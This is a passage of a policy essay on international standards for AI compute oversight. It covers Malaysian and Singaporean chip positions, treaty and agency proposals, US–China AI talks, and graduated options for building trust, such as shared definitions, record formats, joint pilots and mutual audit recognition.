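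On December 1, Prime Minister Anwar Ibrahim told parliament that Malaysia could accept a US condition that chips made there by American companies go only to the US. It would not accept conditions that stopped companies from China or elsewhere from investing in Malaysia and making chips for their own markets. He was discussing chip production, not the remote-access rule, but the same principle could apply to both. Anwar also said Malaysia had "no other choice" if it wanted to develop its semiconductor industry, and mentioned a $15 billion Google project, according to The Straits Times' *Malaysia agrees to US chip export rule for American firms* (2026).

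Malaysia's position is a bigger problem for a club that requires members to exclude Chinese customers than for a standard that requires operators to know who their customers are. Under such a standard, Malaysia could keep accurate records of Chinese customers and still do business with them, and each exporting country would then decide where its chips could go.

Singapore's government stresses the country's reputation, saying it does not "condone companies using their association with Singapore" to break other countries' laws, according to *Singapore defends status as a ‘trusted business hub’* (Ang, 2026). Teo said Singapore would work for "trusted access" to AI infrastructure for legitimate businesses.

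Singapore also complains that cooperation is mainly one-way. Ng reports that its home affairs ministry said the US Justice Department and the FBI had done little to help its chip investigations despite repeated requests, especially in a case involving the American server supplier Super Micro. A common standard could require the exporting country to answer the host country's requests within a fixed time. Without such a rule, Singapore would carry out checks on America's behalf but still lack the evidence for its own cases.

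### A treaty with its own agency

Belfield also proposes an international AI agency modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. It would make national rules more alike and check that governments enforced them. Its permanent staff could update counting methods without a new treaty. Members could also give the agency its own inspectors, data centers for confidential tests and a procedure for appeals.

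Scher and Thiergart's work on verification supports a more restrictive treaty. In November 2025, Scher and other colleagues published a draft agreement, to be led by the US and China, that would prevent the development of superintelligent AI until it is safe. It would ban training runs above 10^24 operations and require countries to register groups of chips with more capacity than 16 H100s. The training limit is a tenth of the EU's compute threshold, and the registration limit is about a fiftieth of the US rule's chip threshold, so inspectors would have to watch far more sites than under today's laws.

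Such a treaty demands much more than a reporting standard. The parties would have to agree that AI is dangerous enough to justify the limits, and then trust verification methods that are not ready for use between rivals. In the US, a treaty also needs the support of two-thirds of the senators voting. Governments could start with an agency that only publishes methods and trains inspectors, and expand its powers if the methods work, but there is a risk that they would never expand them.

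### Talks between the US and China

An agreement without the US or China would leave out one of the two leading AI powers. The two countries are now discussing AI, but not common standards for compute oversight. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* that Bessent proposed the system to Chinese officials in New York in September 2026, and that the talks did not cover chip export controls. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that the two governments announced a regular dialogue a few days later.

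The U.S. and Chinese announcements used almost the same text but different names for the technology. The White House promised a channel for "SI incidents" (SI stands for super intelligence), while China's State Council wrote "AI incidents", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). This difference is harmless because both terms are widely understood, but in a reporting standard, a similar difference over "training run" or "customer" could decide whether a company has to report.

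The dialogue was also meant to cover methods for testing AI, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). On November 19, President Trump and President Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and, according to Bessent, agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. The US remote-access rule took effect the same day. AsiaOne expected the two leaders to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

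Nothing announced so far commits either country to report or verify compute. But the talks show that the two governments can discuss a narrow safety problem while they fight over chips. A method for counting operations could fit into their work on testing, because neither side would have to change its export policy to agree on it. A record of who uses which data center would be much harder to discuss, since the US now uses that information to deny chips to Chinese companies.

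China would have reason to worry about how the US might use Chinese reports, and the US has similar worries about China. Bessent said American AI companies needed to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. A government that sees its lead as a defense will not want to show its rival how large that lead is. This is a reason to share definitions and tests first, and figures for particular companies much later.

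### Do governments see the same danger?

Even leaving China aside, the US opposes strong international regulation of AI. In September 2025, White House science adviser Michael Kratsios told the UN Security Council that the US would "totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control". In February 2026, the General Assembly approved the members of the UN's scientific panel by 117 votes to 2, with the US voting against.

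This position makes a global agency very unlikely for now. Technical standards conflict less with it, because American companies help write many of them and benefit when one product meets the rules of several markets. A later US administration could also change course, and having a tested standard ready would then save time.

Governments also disagree about which risks matter most. The World Internet Conference considers crime, false information and attacks on critical systems the most urgent problems. It also calls for assessing catastrophic risks in advance, such as losing control of highly autonomous systems, but says the conditions that could cause them are poorly understood. Large training runs are most relevant to catastrophic risks. A government mainly worried about fraud or fake videos has less reason to pay for compute oversight, because criminals can use small models for both.

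The disagreement matters less if the standard covers facts that are useful for several purposes. For example, reliable records of who rents large numbers of chips can help investigators examine a cyberattack as well as a dangerous training run. However, the more purposes a record serves, the harder it is for customers to trust that it will not be misused.

### Spies, customers and national computing programs

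Inspections have served as a cover for spying before, and the November rule's exemption for American companies gives other countries a reason to suspect that oversight will also serve American trade interests. Other countries would find a standard written mainly by the US more credible if it applied first to American data centers.

Providers worry that customers will leave for a competitor that asks fewer questions. A common standard reduces that risk by making every provider ask the same questions, so a large provider that already does careful checks may want one. Providers that depend on secretive customers will not want one, and their host governments may take their objections into account, particularly if data centers bring in much of the country's foreign investment.

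Some technology companies have tried to reassure customers by promising neutrality. In 2017, Microsoft proposed that the industry act as a "digital Switzerland" and refuse to help any government carry out cyberattacks. In 2022, the company helped Ukraine defend its networks against Russia. Many people would approve of that choice, but it shows why a foreign government might not rely on a provider's voluntary promise to stay neutral.

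Many countries are also paying for their own computing power to depend less on foreign companies. The EU plans up to five AI "gigafactories" with around 100,000 advanced chips each. If the chips were only as fast as H100s and ran at 40% of peak speed, one site could perform about 3 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, three times California's threshold. India offers researchers and startups subsidized use of more than 38,000 GPUs.

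Publicly funded computing programs spread chips among more owners, and the government may own or fund the data center that it is supposed to supervise. It might then treat outside checks as an attack on its independence. But public money gives governments an easy way to introduce a standard. The EU and India could require common records from everyone who uses a subsidized cluster, without a new law for private data centers.

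### Who would have a say?

Poorer countries often join such agreements after others have written the rules. Researchers at Oxford found in 2025 that only 32 countries had public cloud data centers specialized for AI. If drafting starts with the countries that have AI chips, most countries will be absent. Kenya was the only African founding member of the network of AI institutes.

A government without large data centers has no training runs to report, but it may want affordable access to compute and protection from dangerous models trained elsewhere. It could reasonably ask what it would gain by promising to supervise an industry it doesn't have. Countries with chips could offer computing time, training for regulators and a role in choosing auditors. They could also scale the duties to each country's computing capacity, so that a country with no large clusters would only have to keep a simple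 register and answer urgent questions.

The countries and companies that already lead in AI would have the most influence over a club or agency, and strict limits could make their lead permanent. The draft treaty would cap training at 10^24 operations, and Grok 4 used about 500 times as many. If existing models stayed in use, their owners would have an advantage that no newcomer could legally match.

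Whoever controls an organization that can cut off a country's chips could use that power against political opponents. Governments can reduce this risk by having one body write the standard, another carry out inspections, and members vote on penalties after an appeal, but this also slows the response to a real violation. A standard that only defines terms and records creates much less power to abuse.

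### Starting with the least trust

Governments could begin with shared definitions, a common record format, joint pilots or mutual recognition of audits. These need different amounts of trust.

| Starting point | What the parties would agree on | What each must trust | What it could expose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared definitions | What counts as an operation, a training run, a large customer and an owner | Nothing beyond the published text | Nothing |
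| Common record format | Which facts a provider keeps, and in what units | Nothing, until countries exchange records | Nothing new outside the provider, until then |
| Joint pilots | A harmless test that both sides run and measure | The other side's people and equipment during the test | Some details of the test site |
| Mutual recognition | Accepting a certificate from the other country | The other country's auditors, courts and ownership records | Only the certificate, but a bad audit could go unnoticed |

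Common definitions would require the least trust, but they would also achieve the least because they would not reveal hidden training runs. The European Commission's guidelines on compute are a natural first draft, although other governments would want the power to change them.

A common record format would be useful even if nobody outside a country could see its providers' records, because every provider would collect the same facts from the start. If two governments later agreed to compare records, they would already have several years of usable data. Without a common format, they might find that one country's providers had recorded chip-hours while the other's had recorded only monthly bills.

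A joint pilot could be small enough to involve no secrets. Training an open model with 1 billion parameters on 20 billion tokens of public text takes about 1.2 × 10^20 operations. Eight H100s running at 40% of their peak would finish in about ten and a half hours. One country could carry out the run while another estimated its size from the billing record and a power meter. The billing record alone would give an upper limit of about 3 × 10^20 operations, so both countries could see how much the meter improved the estimate. They could then swap roles, and later try to disguise runs from each other. A failure at this size would cost little, though a success would not prove that the method works on 100,000 chips.

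Mutual recognition needs the most trust, but computer security offers a useful precedent. Under the Common Criteria Recognition Arrangement, about 30 countries, including the US, Malaysia and Singapore but not China, accept each other's security certificates for products such as smart cards and network equipment. Since 2014, they have generally limited recognition to basic levels of testing or to requirements they wrote together. A member can also refuse a certificate on national security grounds.

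A compute arrangement could have similar limits. The US might accept a Malaysian auditor's certificate that a data center had the declared number of chips and had checked who owns its large customers, but still send its own officials if it suspected smuggling. In return, a certified Malaysian operator could receive chips on the same terms as an American one.
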